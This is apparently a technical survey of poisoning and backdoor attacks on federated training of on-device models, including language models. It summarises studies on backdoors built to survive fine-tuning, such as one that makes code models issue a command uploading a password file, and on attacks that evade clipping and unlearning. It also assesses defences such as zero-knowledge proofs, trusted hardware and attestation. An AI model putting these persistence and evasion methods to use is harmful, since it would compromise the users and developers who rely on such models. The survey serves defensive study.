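RoRA, the proposed remedy, makes three changes to LoRA. During training, it randomly drops about a tenth of the base weights, which forces the adapter to learn more of the task itself. It also penalizes the adapter for overlapping with patterns in the base weights, where the trigger may be stored. After training, it rescales the adapter in each layer so that its largest singular value matches that of the base. Each training step takes 6% to 17% longer.

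RoRA was less reliable when the trigger was a whole sentence. With such triggers, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa on the grammar task. Rescaling has to be combined with the other two changes, because multiplying an ordinary LoRA adapter by a very large factor suppressed the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

None of this training was federated. A server could rescale the averaged adapter even under secure aggregation, because rescaling requires only the average. However, rescaling by a factor of 40, for example, would also make a small poisoned change from malicious clients 40 times as large, so a remedy for a tampered base model could make poisoned updates more dangerous.

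### Backdoors built to survive fine-tuning

The supplier of a base model can design a backdoor that legitimate training will reinforce. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) do this with P-Trojan, an attack that searches for trigger words whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the legitimate task.

Researchers tested P-Trojan on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for phones. After planting the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on programming and mathematics. In Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first stage and 2% after the second. P-Trojan still worked at least 99% of the time in all three models. The change from reviews to programming is much larger than the usual drift in what people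 type, so new user data alone may not remove such a backdoor.

The second stage included some film reviews to keep the model from forgetting its original task. Cui and colleagues also tried other ways to train Qwen2.5-1.5B at this stage:

| Training on programming and mathematics | Backdoor success | Accuracy on film reviews | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67% | 81% | 45.8% |
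| All weights, with film reviews mixed in | 100% | 88% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 9.8% |

Everything that protected the old skill also protected the backdoor. The partly frozen model learned little programming, so its backdoor may have survived because the model hardly changed.

This is discouraging for the security of phones, which usually have the resources to train only an adapter or the last layer. The language-model experiments don't test last-layer training separately. The nearest evidence comes from the result for frozen weights and from Hong and colleagues' image models, where hidden behaviour survived when only the last layer was retrained but not when the whole network was.

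Larger models lose ordinary backdoors more readily than the LoRA results might suggest, at least with extensive training. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three programming models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A particular comment in the code made the model issue a command to upload a file of passwords. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for solving programming tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

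A success rate of 7% can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

Zhan and colleagues then made the backdoor more durable with PersistBD. Before release, the attacker trains an adapter that strengthens the backdoor and brings its gradient closer to that of honest training, then merges it into the model. The attacker had no access to the developer's data and used similar programming tasks instead. After both stages of clean training, the success rates were 22%, 76% and 36%.

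Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the number of test tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, even before PersistBD was applied. A developer who could compare the model with the original would notice the drop. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such drop, because its clean version had solved none of the tasks.

### Backdoors planted through updates

A malicious client has much less control over the shared model than the supplier of the base model, and honest clients' updates immediately begin to overwrite the behaviour that client plants. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reduces this interference by changing only parameters that honest clients rarely change much.

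The attacker first estimates the honest update from how the shared model changed in the previous round. If four parameters changed by 0.40, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.35, the attacker leaves the first and fourth alone and trains the backdoor into the other two. In practice, the attacker needs to avoid only a small share of the parameters, because a few of them account for most of the change in a typical round.

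Zhang, Panda and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack stops during which it still works at least half the time. Their main experiments trained a small next-word predictor on Reddit posts, with ten of 8,000 simulated devices taking part in each round. The Neurotoxin attack raised the lifespan from 11 rounds to 67 in one test, and from 32 to 122 when the trigger was a single common word. The researchers state in the abstract that Neurotoxin doubles the durability of earlier attacks, and in the discussion that the usual gain is two to five times.

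The server clipped updates throughout, as tightly as it could without slowing honest training. When the server also added a little random noise, Neurotoxin lasted 41 rounds instead of 70, but the ordinary attack lasted only 13.

A larger test used 100 devices per round, with one compromised device in each round the attacker joined. The planted behaviour's lifespan rose from 56 rounds to 154. The attacker sent 150 of 300,000 updates, or 0.05%, five times the practical ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for model poisoning. Even 154 rounds is short compared with the 3,000 in Google's Japanese keyboard run. An attacker who stopped halfway through such a run would probably fail, but one who was active shortly before the release might succeed.

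In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated several attacks under the same conditions and found that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on the malicious clients sharing a dataset. If their data differ, they choose different parameters to avoid, and their combined changes overlap more with those of honest clients. This weakness is not much of an obstacle in practice, because an attacker who controls several phones could give them all the same poisoned examples. Dao and colleagues also point out that the original experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which may have made it look stronger than it was.

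How far the server moves the model in each round also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In BackFed, large steps helped the attacker plant a backdoor quickly but also helped honest clients remove it, while small steps slowed both. Dao and colleagues recommend moving the model 40% to 60% of the way towards the clients' average. They tested this on small image models, and there is no reason to expect the same range to suit adapters.

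Newer attacks last longer in simulations. *SPA* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after three malicious clients stopped, though the server had no defence in that test. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. Its backdoor stayed effective under the FLAME defence, while Neurotoxin's gradually faded.

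Some attacks may survive further training because they exploit weaknesses the model already had, rather than planted behaviour. Several recent attacks adjust the trigger to do this. In BackFed, one such trigger worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. Honest training has no planted change to undo in such attacks, so they can keep working as long as the weakness remains.

An attacker-controlled phone would take part in training only occasionally, which might make its backdoor weaker but longer-lasting. *STAIN-FL* (2026) compared continuous and occasional poisoning in a simulation of federated surveillance systems. Under plain averaging, the continuous attack had a higher peak success rate on average, 77% against 57%. But in one comparison, its success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds of the attack's end, while the occasional attack's took 250 rounds.

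The best parameters to poison also depend on the type of model. *SDBA* (2024) found that, in one kind of text model, the planted behaviour lasted longest when the attacker poisoned all the parameters that carry information from one word to the next but few of those that process new input. The transformers used as foundation models are built differently, so this choice doesn't directly apply to them.

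With LoRA, an attacker would have fewer neglected parameters to choose from. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) offers some evidence that smaller adapters are harder to poison. In its experiments, a malicious server planted backdoors during federated training of two 8-billion-parameter models. Planting was harder through adapters of rank 512 than through those of rank 1,024 or full fine-tuning. However, rank 512 is still 64 times the rank in the earlier LoRA example. LoRA may therefore make a new backdoor harder to plant while protecting one already in the base model.

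Further training removes a backdoor only if the new data are clean. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, honest clients unknowingly held poisoned examples, so each additional round would reinforce the backdoor. Neurotoxin and BackFed assume that the remaining clients are clean. They also use fixed datasets, so they don't show whether a backdoor survives as users' habits change.

### Removing a backdoor after discovery

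The simplest response to a poisoned update is to restore a version of the model from before the attack. The developer has to know when the attack began, and loses whatever the model has learned from honest clients since then. Restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the base model was tampered with. The developer then needs a new base model, and the old adapter probably won't work well with it because an adapter is trained to work with particular base weights.

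A developer who knows the trigger can counter the backdoor directly by training the model on inputs that contain it, paired with correct answers. This is much easier than relying on clean examples to overwrite the backdoor, but it can miss other triggers.

Federated unlearning tries to remove one client's influence on a model without retraining it from scratch. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) includes a backdoor as a test case, in which one client adds a small white square to its images of handwritten digits and labels them all as nines. Unlearning succeeds only if the model stops responding to the square and recognizes the digits correctly again. The server must first identify the client to remove, which it usually can't do when secure aggregation is used and phones have no lasting identifiers.

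Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *BadFU* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious client trains on backdoor examples together with camouflage examples that hide their effect. The client later asks the server to unlearn the camouflage examples, which activates the backdoor. Pruning can similarly activate hidden behaviour. A keyboard developer that deletes people's contributions on request would need to retest the model after each deletion.

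A developer could also leave the backdoor in place and block inputs that activate it. Cui and colleagues tried a detector called BadActs on their poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B model. The detector caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. That many false alarms would be unacceptable in most products, though the detector might serve as a temporary measure while the developer prepares a new release.

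### Training, compressing and releasing again

No published experiment seems to have followed a backdoor through repeated cycles of federated training, compression and release. Durability experiments measure how quickly honest training weakens a backdoor in the model being trained, but users receive a compressed copy, which can behave differently.

Suppose an attacker raises a weight from 0.24 to 0.34, and the release rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. The released weight changes from 0.2 to 0.3. Honest training then lowers the full-precision weight to 0.26, undoing four fifths of the attacker's change, but the next release still rounds it to 0.3. If this happened to enough weights, the backdoor could look nearly gone on the server and remain fully active on phones. If honest training lowered the weight slightly further, to 0.24, the released weight would return to 0.2.

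Training only an adapter and shipping it separately, at higher precision than the base model, would avoid this problem. An experiment to settle whether planted behaviour survives further training would need thousands of clients that each take part once or twice, an attacker who stops partway through, and a test of the compressed model at every release.

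## Tests of poisoning under production conditions

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues made this calculation because many published attacks assume shares of that size. They tested existing attacks, and stronger ones of their own, with far fewer attackers and many more clients. The tests were still simulations on public data, because the datasets behind real federated products are proprietary.

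### Lowering accuracy with very few attackers

The attackers in these tests only want to make the model worse. Data poisoners relabel their examples. Model poisoners train the model to increase its errors, then scale the update to do as much damage as the server's defence allows.

| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | LeNet |
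| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | VGG9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | Small fully connected network |

With plain averaging and no defence, accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients poison the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

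Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust". That is hard to reconcile with a ten-point fall in accuracy on FEMNIST, which means 60% more mistakes. They also call a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production service. By that standard, model poisoning did significant damage on all three datasets. "Highly robust" makes more sense as a reply to earlier papers, which had argued that a single compromised client could stop plain averaging from converging.

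The FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent. The paper's introduction gives the losses shown in the table, 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, but the detailed results give about 5 and 2 points, respectively.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point at the practical ceilings, and most lowered it by less than 1 point even with 1% of clients compromised. Norm bounding did about as well as the more elaborate rules, although it only has to measure the length of each update.

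Norm bounding did worse in a longer test, in which 0.1% of clients poisoned the model for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by up to 5 points under norm bounding but did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. A 0.1% share is ten times the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning, but the result suggests that small, clipped malicious updates can add up over many rounds.

Limiting how much data each client can use also helps. An honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, while the data poisoners in the table had 20,000 to 50,000. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited data poisoners to 100 times as much data as an honest client and used a defence, the attacks had a negligible effect.

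### How the score treats a ruined model

Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage by comparing the best accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. This measure suits a developer who saves every version and releases the best one, but it does not reflect what happens after the best round.

With plain averaging, the model stops learning as soon as the server picks one model poisoner, because nothing limits the size of the poisoned update. The score then mostly depends on how far training had got by then. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, the server picks an attacker in about 0.5% of rounds, so the first would appear after 200 rounds on average in a 500-round run.

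Larger rounds would remove this delay. With 6,500 clients per round, as in Google's Japanese keyboard run, an attacker would take part in about half of all rounds, and training would barely start. Much of plain averaging's apparent robustness therefore comes from the small rounds in the simulation. Google's production keyboard models use differential privacy, which clips updates, so the results for norm bounding are more relevant to those models.

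The tests also leave out backdoors. In their appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple relabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though similar relabelling doesn't affect overall accuracy. Their reassuring results for accuracy attacks therefore can't be extended to backdoors.

### Backdoors with uneven data and devices

Chen and colleagues, who calculated that an attacker might need 71 of 100 clients, tested backdoors in March 2026 with a software library called TFLlib. Each simulation had 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious. The server picked ten clients at random each round and used plain averaging with no defence.

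Chen and colleagues compared an "ideal" setting, in which data were evenly spread and devices and connections were equally good, with a "practical" one. In the practical setting, clients had different mixes of data, some had slower devices and did less training, and some had poor connections and often failed to return an update. They tested six backdoor attacks, four of which could run on text and tables, using two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets.

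Most attack papers report the success rate in the final round. Chen and colleagues instead average it over the last 10% of rounds, and call the result backdoor specificity accuracy (BSA). A second measure, backdoor specificity variance (BSV), shows how much the rate fluctuates. Despite its name, it is a standard deviation. This invented example uses only five rounds:

| Attack | Success rate in each round | Final round | BSA | BSV |
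|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Erratic | 20%, 100%, 20%, 60%, 100% | 100% | 60% | 36 points |

The erratic attack looks much better if only the final round is scored, though both attacks work equally often on average. Chen and colleagues calculate the same two measures for accuracy on ordinary inputs, to see whether the attack would be noticeable. An unstable backdoor can still do harm, because the developer might release the model from a round in which the backdoor worked 100% of the time.

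In the ideal setting, several attacks worked almost everywhere. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the dataset:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack using rare inputs remained effective at every share of malicious clients, while three others did much worse.
- On Purchase100, an attack that splits the trigger among several clients did well at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point.
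- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, IMDB film reviews and AG News articles, several attacks still had high average success rates.

Attack success rates fluctuated widely on the two image datasets and the two tabular ones. Chen and colleagues consider the stronger attacks on text among the most worrying because they worked without much loss of ordinary accuracy. Adding malicious clients didn't always make an attack stronger.

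Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to attackers not taking part in every round. But they define the two settings as differing only in data, devices and connections, so the comparison can't show how much random participation matters. They also rule out scaling up updates as unrealistic, yet include model replacement, which depends on scaling. They don't give the scaling factor, so model replacement's poor results on tabular data are hard to interpret.

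The scale is also a limitation, because even one malicious client in 100 is a far larger share than model poisoning can reach in practice. TFLlib includes attacks that lower overall accuracy, but Chen and colleagues did not report on them because the results were incomplete.

Simulating more clients doesn't solve this problem if the attacker's share stays the same. The BackFed benchmark by Dao and colleagues includes a dataset of tweets from 660,120 users, but it assumes that 10% of clients are compromised, which would be about 66,000 people's devices.

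Dao and colleagues also found software errors in published attacks. Most of the attacks add the trigger after processing such as normalization, although a real attacker would have to put it in the original image. The code for one attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values that no real image could produce. A3FL became much less effective once Dao and colleagues corrected this.

### Defences in federated learning software

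Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. They found built-in defences against poisoning in only three: IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic platform Flower. All three offer Krum, and FederatedScope and Flower also offer Bulyan, a related rule. They listed none for the other 11, which include software from Google, Microsoft, Huawei and ByteDance.

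This probably understates the protection available. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which limits the length of updates when it applies to whole clients. The survey also covers toolkits, some meant only for simulations, and a company may add its own checks in production. However, a platform that offers Krum doesn't necessarily use it by default.

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, attacked four of the platforms without a listed defence: TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL. Their attack plants a backdoor in neurons that ordinary training rarely changes. When they tested it on a model that predicts whether people will repay loans, a single malicious client succeeded more than 93% of the time on all four platforms.

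An attacker with full control of a device was able to replace the finished model before upload on both TensorFlow Federated and PySyft, even though these platforms let the server direct each step of a client's training, which should make tampering harder. The attack added less than 30 seconds, and the platforms' servers typically wait up to two minutes for a client.

These tests ran real software, but not under the conditions of a phone deployment. The loan task had 51 clients, so one attacker was about 2% of them. *DOPA* (2025) also reports a successful backdoor from a single client that takes part only occasionally, but one client can be a large share of the clients in a small simulation.

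Shi and colleagues also varied the share of clients the attacker controlled in a test on handwritten characters. Without a defence, 1% of clients was enough for the backdoor to reach almost 100% success, but with norm bounding the attacker needed about 10%.

### Attackers that don't communicate

Many attacks assume that compromised phones share information and coordinate their updates, which requires a control server that defenders might detect. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested an attack in which each phone works alone. The phone computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction. It limits the size of the shift based on how much the shared model has recently been changing, so that the update doesn't stand out.

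The main cross-device test used the Purchase data, with 10,000 clients, of which 1% were picked per round and 20% were malicious. A second test used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 50,000 clients and the same percentages. Accuracy without an attack was between 71% and 76% in both tests. The next table shows how many percentage points the stronger version of XFED lowered accuracy by.

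| Rule or defence | Loss on Purchase | Loss on EMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.7 | 60.9 |
| Median | 44.7 | 14.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.2 | 15.6 |
| FLAME | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| FreqFed | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| FoolsGold | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| FLTrust | 2.9 | 1.8 |

FLTrust did best because the server trains on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to the server's own. The trusted data must be representative, though. In another test on Purchase, FLTrust's accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when 70% of the trusted examples came from one class.

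Mouri and colleagues say their results contradict the view that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. But when 20% of all clients are malicious and 100 are picked per round, a typical round includes about 20 attackers, and a round with none is practically impossible. In Google's Japanese run, 20% would have been 7.1 million phones. The attack is also weaker when the share of malicious clients is lower. Under SignGuard, a defence that compares the signs of updates, the loss on Purchase was about 73 points with 20% malicious clients and 22 points with 5%. Mouri and colleagues didn't test shares below 1%, nor did they test norm bounding on its own, the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

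They argue that malware could infect many phones if the phones didn't have to coordinate. Attackers would then avoid the cost and risk of running a control server, but the malware would still have to get past each phone's security and alter the training process there.

XFED also relies on information that a phone would usually lack in cross-device training. It estimates a safe size for its malicious change from the last eight changes in the shared model, and Mouri and colleagues describe a server that sends the model to every client in every round. In cross-device training, only the selected phones receive it. With 1% selected in each of 500 rounds, a phone would receive the model about five times, usually many rounds apart. Sharing copies between phones would help, but the phones would then no longer be working alone.

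### Why the results differ

| Study | Attacker's goal | Attacker's share | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lower accuracy | 0.01% | None | Loss of 3.7 to 10 points |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lower accuracy | 1% | Norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean | Mostly under 1 point lost |
| Chen and colleagues (TFLlib) | Backdoor | 1% to 10% | None | Strong on several image and text tasks, weak or unstable on others |
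| Shi and colleagues | Backdoor | 1% | None | Almost 100% success |
| Shi and colleagues | Backdoor | 10% | Norm bounding | High success |
| Mouri and colleagues (Purchase) | Lower accuracy | 20% | Nine different defences | Loss of 3 to 73 points |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the share of clients the attacker controls. A defence can work well when that share is 1% and fail when it is 20%. For a keyboard with tens of millions of eligible phones, the low shares are much more realistic. A small app, or a service that can't keep out fake clients, might face the higher ones.

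An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy needs poisoned updates to outweigh honest ones on inputs that nearly every client has. Fewer honest updates counteract a backdoor on rare inputs, so a defence that protects overall accuracy when 1% of clients are malicious may still fail to stop the backdoor.

The same attack can also look mild or severe depending on how it is scored. Suppose a FEMNIST model reaches 73% accuracy, and then one poisoned update reduces it to guessing, or about 2% accuracy with 62 possible characters. Shejwalkar and colleagues would compare the 73% peak with the 83% of an unattacked model and report a loss of 10 points. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last 10% of rounds, so they would report a loss of about 81 points. A developer who saves earlier versions could still release the 73% model, but would have lost the rest of the training run.

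The tests suggest that an attacker within the 0.01% ceiling is unlikely to do much damage to overall accuracy if the server limits the length of updates. They provide much less evidence about backdoors, because none of the four studies in the table tested one against norm bounding at such a low share. The Neurotoxin experiment came closer, since it clipped updates and its attacker sent 0.05% of them. The backdoor still worked, which is a reason not to treat norm bounding as sufficient.

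### What a compressed foundation model might change

None of these tests used a compressed foundation model like those on phones. The closest was TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model distilled from BERT, which Chen and colleagues used for the text tasks. It is far smaller than the models that phones now run, and the tests didn't involve quantization. Backdoors worked well on the text tasks, so there is no sign that pretraining or distillation protects a model. But those tasks also differed from the others in data and learning rate, so the result doesn't show that pretrained models are easier to attack.

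Attacks on overall accuracy would probably do less harm to a foundation model. It is already useful before federated training begins, so if an attacker ruins the run, the developer can release the starting model and lose only the improvement.

Backdoors are a greater concern. The network in the Purchase test by Shejwalkar and colleagues had about 718,000 parameters. A rank-8 LoRA adapter covering at least eleven 4,096 by 4,096 matrices has more, so training only an adapter wouldn't necessarily leave an attacker fewer parameters to alter than in these tests. A backdoor can also change a language model's output in more ways than a classifier's, for example by inserting a link, and a routine accuracy test may not cover them.

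Studying the base model would also help data poisoners. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that one of their data-poisoning attacks was weaker when the attacker guessed the wrong model design.

Compression could change these results in either direction, because rounding can erase a small poisoned change or make it larger. None of the tests in this section measured a quantized copy, but in the federated experiment by Hong and colleagues, the backdoor was much stronger at 4 bits than at full precision. For a compressed foundation model, the tests in this section therefore probably overstate the danger to overall accuracy and understate the danger from backdoors.

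## Checking updates and devices without seeing private data

Krum, the median and most other filters compare one client's update with another's. They can't do this under secure aggregation, because the server learns only the sum of the updates. In the earlier three-client example, client A contributes +0.02 and sends 2.72 after masking. If A contributes +0.42 instead, it sends 3.12. Both masked values look random, so the server learns only that the total is 0.42 and can't tell that it should have been 0.02. A client can also make the sum meaningless by applying the wrong mask.

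The clients could run Krum jointly on encrypted updates, but the general-purpose cryptography this requires has too much overhead to be practical, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues point out in *RoFL* (2021). Of the 14 platforms Chen and colleagues surveyed, seven list secure aggregation, and only IBM's platform and Flower also list a robust rule such as Krum, though a developer may not be able to use the two together. In 2019, Kairouz and colleagues named zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware as two general ways to verify hidden computations.

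### Proving that a hidden update is short

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. RoFL uses such proofs to enforce norm bounding, which clients could otherwise skip. Each client rounds every parameter of its update to a small integer w and seals it in a commitment, gʷhʳ, where g and h are public values and r is a secret mask. The client can't change w afterwards, and the server can't read it. But the server can add sealed numbers by multiplying their commitments:

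gʷ¹hʳ¹ × gʷ²hʳ² = gʷ¹⁺ʷ²hʳ¹⁺ʳ²

Once the protocol reveals the sum of the masks, the server can compute the sum of the updates and nothing else. Each client also proves that every sealed number lies within a permitted range. If there is a limit on the update's overall length, the client also proves that the squares of these numbers add up to less than the limit. The length check needs the range proof because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped at 101, an update of (10, 1) would have squares adding up to 101, which would count as 0 and pass the length check.

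The guarantee is therefore only as strong as norm bounding itself. Lycklama and colleagues put one attacker in every round and capped updates at 1.5 times the median length that clients reported. Backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10% success, but those on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Adding an artificial trigger to common inputs made them behave like rare ones. This is a concern for language models because an attacker can choose any odd phrase as a trigger.

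The next table gives the time per training round with 48 clients, all running on cloud servers and not on phones.

| Model | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | Limit on each parameter, with spot checks | Limit on overall length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognizer | 19,000 | 2 s | 20 s | 131 s |
| Small image classifier | 62,000 | 2 s | 38 s | 280 s |
| ResNet-20 | 273,000 | 21 s | 131 s | 2,250 s (estimate) |
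| Text generator | 818,000 | 881 s | 1,114 s | 5,623 s (estimate) |

Spot checks save time because the server picks which parameters to check after clients have committed to them. If a share v of the parameters exceeds the limit, k checks miss the violation with probability about (1 − v)ᵏ. Lycklama and colleagues assume that v is at least 0.5%, in which case about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of a miss to one in 100 million, whatever the size of the model. If an attacker puts oversized values in only 0.01% of the parameters, the same number of checks catches the attack 31% of the time. The concentrated poison that Guo and colleagues designed might evade the checks this way. A limit of m on each parameter is also looser than the same limit on the update's length, since an update with 818,000 parameters can be about 900 × m long.

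Spot checks don't reduce the upload, which was 51 megabytes per client for 262,000 parameters. An adapter on 100 matrices like the one in the LoRA example has about 6.6 million parameters, so at the same rate each phone would upload 1.3 gigabytes per round instead of 13 megabytes. Separate limits on A and B also wouldn't rule out Gradient Assembly Poisoning, which passed checks of that kind. Freezing a shared A helps because the length of BA can't exceed the length of B multiplied by A's largest singular value, so a limit on B also limits BA.

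RoFL has to abandon a round when it detects cheating. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that removes the cheaters and still delivers the sum, so a malicious client can do no more than submit a false update within the permitted limits. It needs three exchanges of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for the closest earlier protocol. In simulations with 1,000 clients, the protocol took 37 to 55 seconds. The largest update had about 16,000 values, a quarter of the adapter for a single matrix, and took a client 15 seconds to process on an Apple M4, a laptop-class chip. Ma and colleagues say large language models are out of scope.

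*VeriLoRA* (2025) handles models with billions of parameters and proves that a LoRA fine-tuning run followed the prescribed steps, without revealing the model or the data. The paper isn't about federated learning, and it leaves proofs that need less hardware and time to future work. If phones could produce such proofs, they couldn't alter their updates directly, but they could still run the correct program on false examples.

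### Filtering inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware on the server lets a program examine every update without the company's staff being able to see it. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), a phone checks a signed statement from the hardware before uploading, to confirm which code manages the encryption keys. This check is called remote attestation. The phone then attaches a policy to its data, and the key manager releases the decryption key only to programs that the policy names. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar check with Intel's hardware.

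A program in this position could run a robust aggregation rule on individual updates. Krum would be a poor choice because it outputs one client's update, and publishing that update would reveal what the hardware is meant to hide. A rule that averages many accepted updates would be better, provided the developer recalculates the privacy noise for that rule.

Google's production version also changes what an attacker can do, although Daly and colleagues designed it for privacy and report no poisoning tests. Phones upload their examples before training starts, so a malicious phone never receives the model during training and can't adapt its attack to it. The attacker is left with the weaker of the two practical attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues identified, which is to poison the data once without seeing the model. In the Japanese run, training used all 17.8 million uploads about equally,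 so an attacker would have gained little by keeping a rack of phones charging and available day and night. In the English run, each phone's data was used in at most three of the 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight under the older system.

Google publishes the program so that outsiders can check its privacy, but attackers can read it too. Developers may keep a step secret if it processes each person's data separately. A filter that checks one upload at a time could therefore stay secret, but one that compares uploads would have to be public.

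The protection depends on the hardware. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels (clues such as timing or memory use) from the attacks they defend against. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) reports side channels in Google's platform that an insider could exploit to get around differential privacy. These flaws threaten users' privacy more than they help someone poison the model.

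Trusted hardware is the most promising of these approaches for foundation models, mainly because the phone doesn't have to do the training. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters and describes models with billions of parameters as out of reach, even with LoRA. Google's trusted-hardware system needs as few as 14 machines for models of the size it has trained so far, but much larger models may need GPUs inside the trusted environment.

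### Noise and a trusted reference

Differential privacy also gives a limited guarantee against poisoning. Ignoring δ, one phone can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a backdoored model, by at most eᵋ. For k phones working together, the limit is roughly eᵏᵋ.

Google has trained more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues. If a particular backdoor had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing by accident, one malicious phone could raise that to 2.7 in a million at ε = 0.994, and ten phones could raise it to about 2%. At ε = 13.69, a single phone could raise it to 88%. These figures are upper limits, but the guarantee offers no useful protection against 3,550 malicious phones, which would be 0.01% of the Japanese phone population. It also fails if a malicious phone can skip the clipping. Noise also degrades large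 models in small federations, as the FedGraph experiments showed.

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data. Let g₀ be the server's update and gᵢ a client's. The server stretches or shrinks gᵢ to the length of g₀ and gives it this weight:

weight = max(0, cosine similarity of gᵢ and g₀)

Suppose the server's update is (3, 4). If an attacker sends (−30, −40), the server gives it a weight of 0 because it points the opposite way. If the attacker sends (7, 1) instead, its cosine similarity to the server's update is 0.71, so the server accepts it with a weight of 0.71 after shrinking it to (4.95, 0.71), the same length as its own update. The weighted average of this and one honest update of (3, 4), which has a weight of 1, is (3.81, 2.64), well away from the direction of the honest update.

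A backdoor needs only such sideways movement, and a model with millions of parameters has many directions for it. The server's clean data won't contain the trigger, so nothing in g₀ opposes the backdoor. FLTrust held up best in the accuracy attacks by Mouri and colleagues, but it depends on representative trusted data, and a keyboard company would struggle to collect clean text that represents everyone. FLTrust also needs access to each update, so on phones it would need trusted hardware or a much more complex proof than RoFL's.

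### What a phone can prove about itself

Phones can also use attestation to prove their state to the server. The server sends a fresh random number. A protected part of the phone signs this number and a description of the phone's software, using a key certified by the manufacturer. A valid answer shows that the message came from real hardware and describes the software at that moment. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

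Attestation doesn't show that the training data came from real use. A genuine phone would pass even if a script typed the same sentence on it all night, and its training program would correctly compute an update from that fake text. Attestation can, however, force an attacker to poison the data instead of altering the update directly, which rules out model replacement and most of the carefully shaped updates described earlier. This protection depends on the phone's operating system staying intact after the check.

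A stronger version proves which code did the training. According to Daly and colleagues' review of earlier systems, Intel's OpenFL runs training inside trusted hardware on the client, and the server checks which code ran before accepting the update. On a phone, the shortage of protected memory that already makes inference difficult would also hinder this kind of training. In 2024, Daly, Eichner and colleagues described checking the code on devices as "possible but difficult" and listed mutual attestation between phones and servers as a goal for 2025 and beyond.

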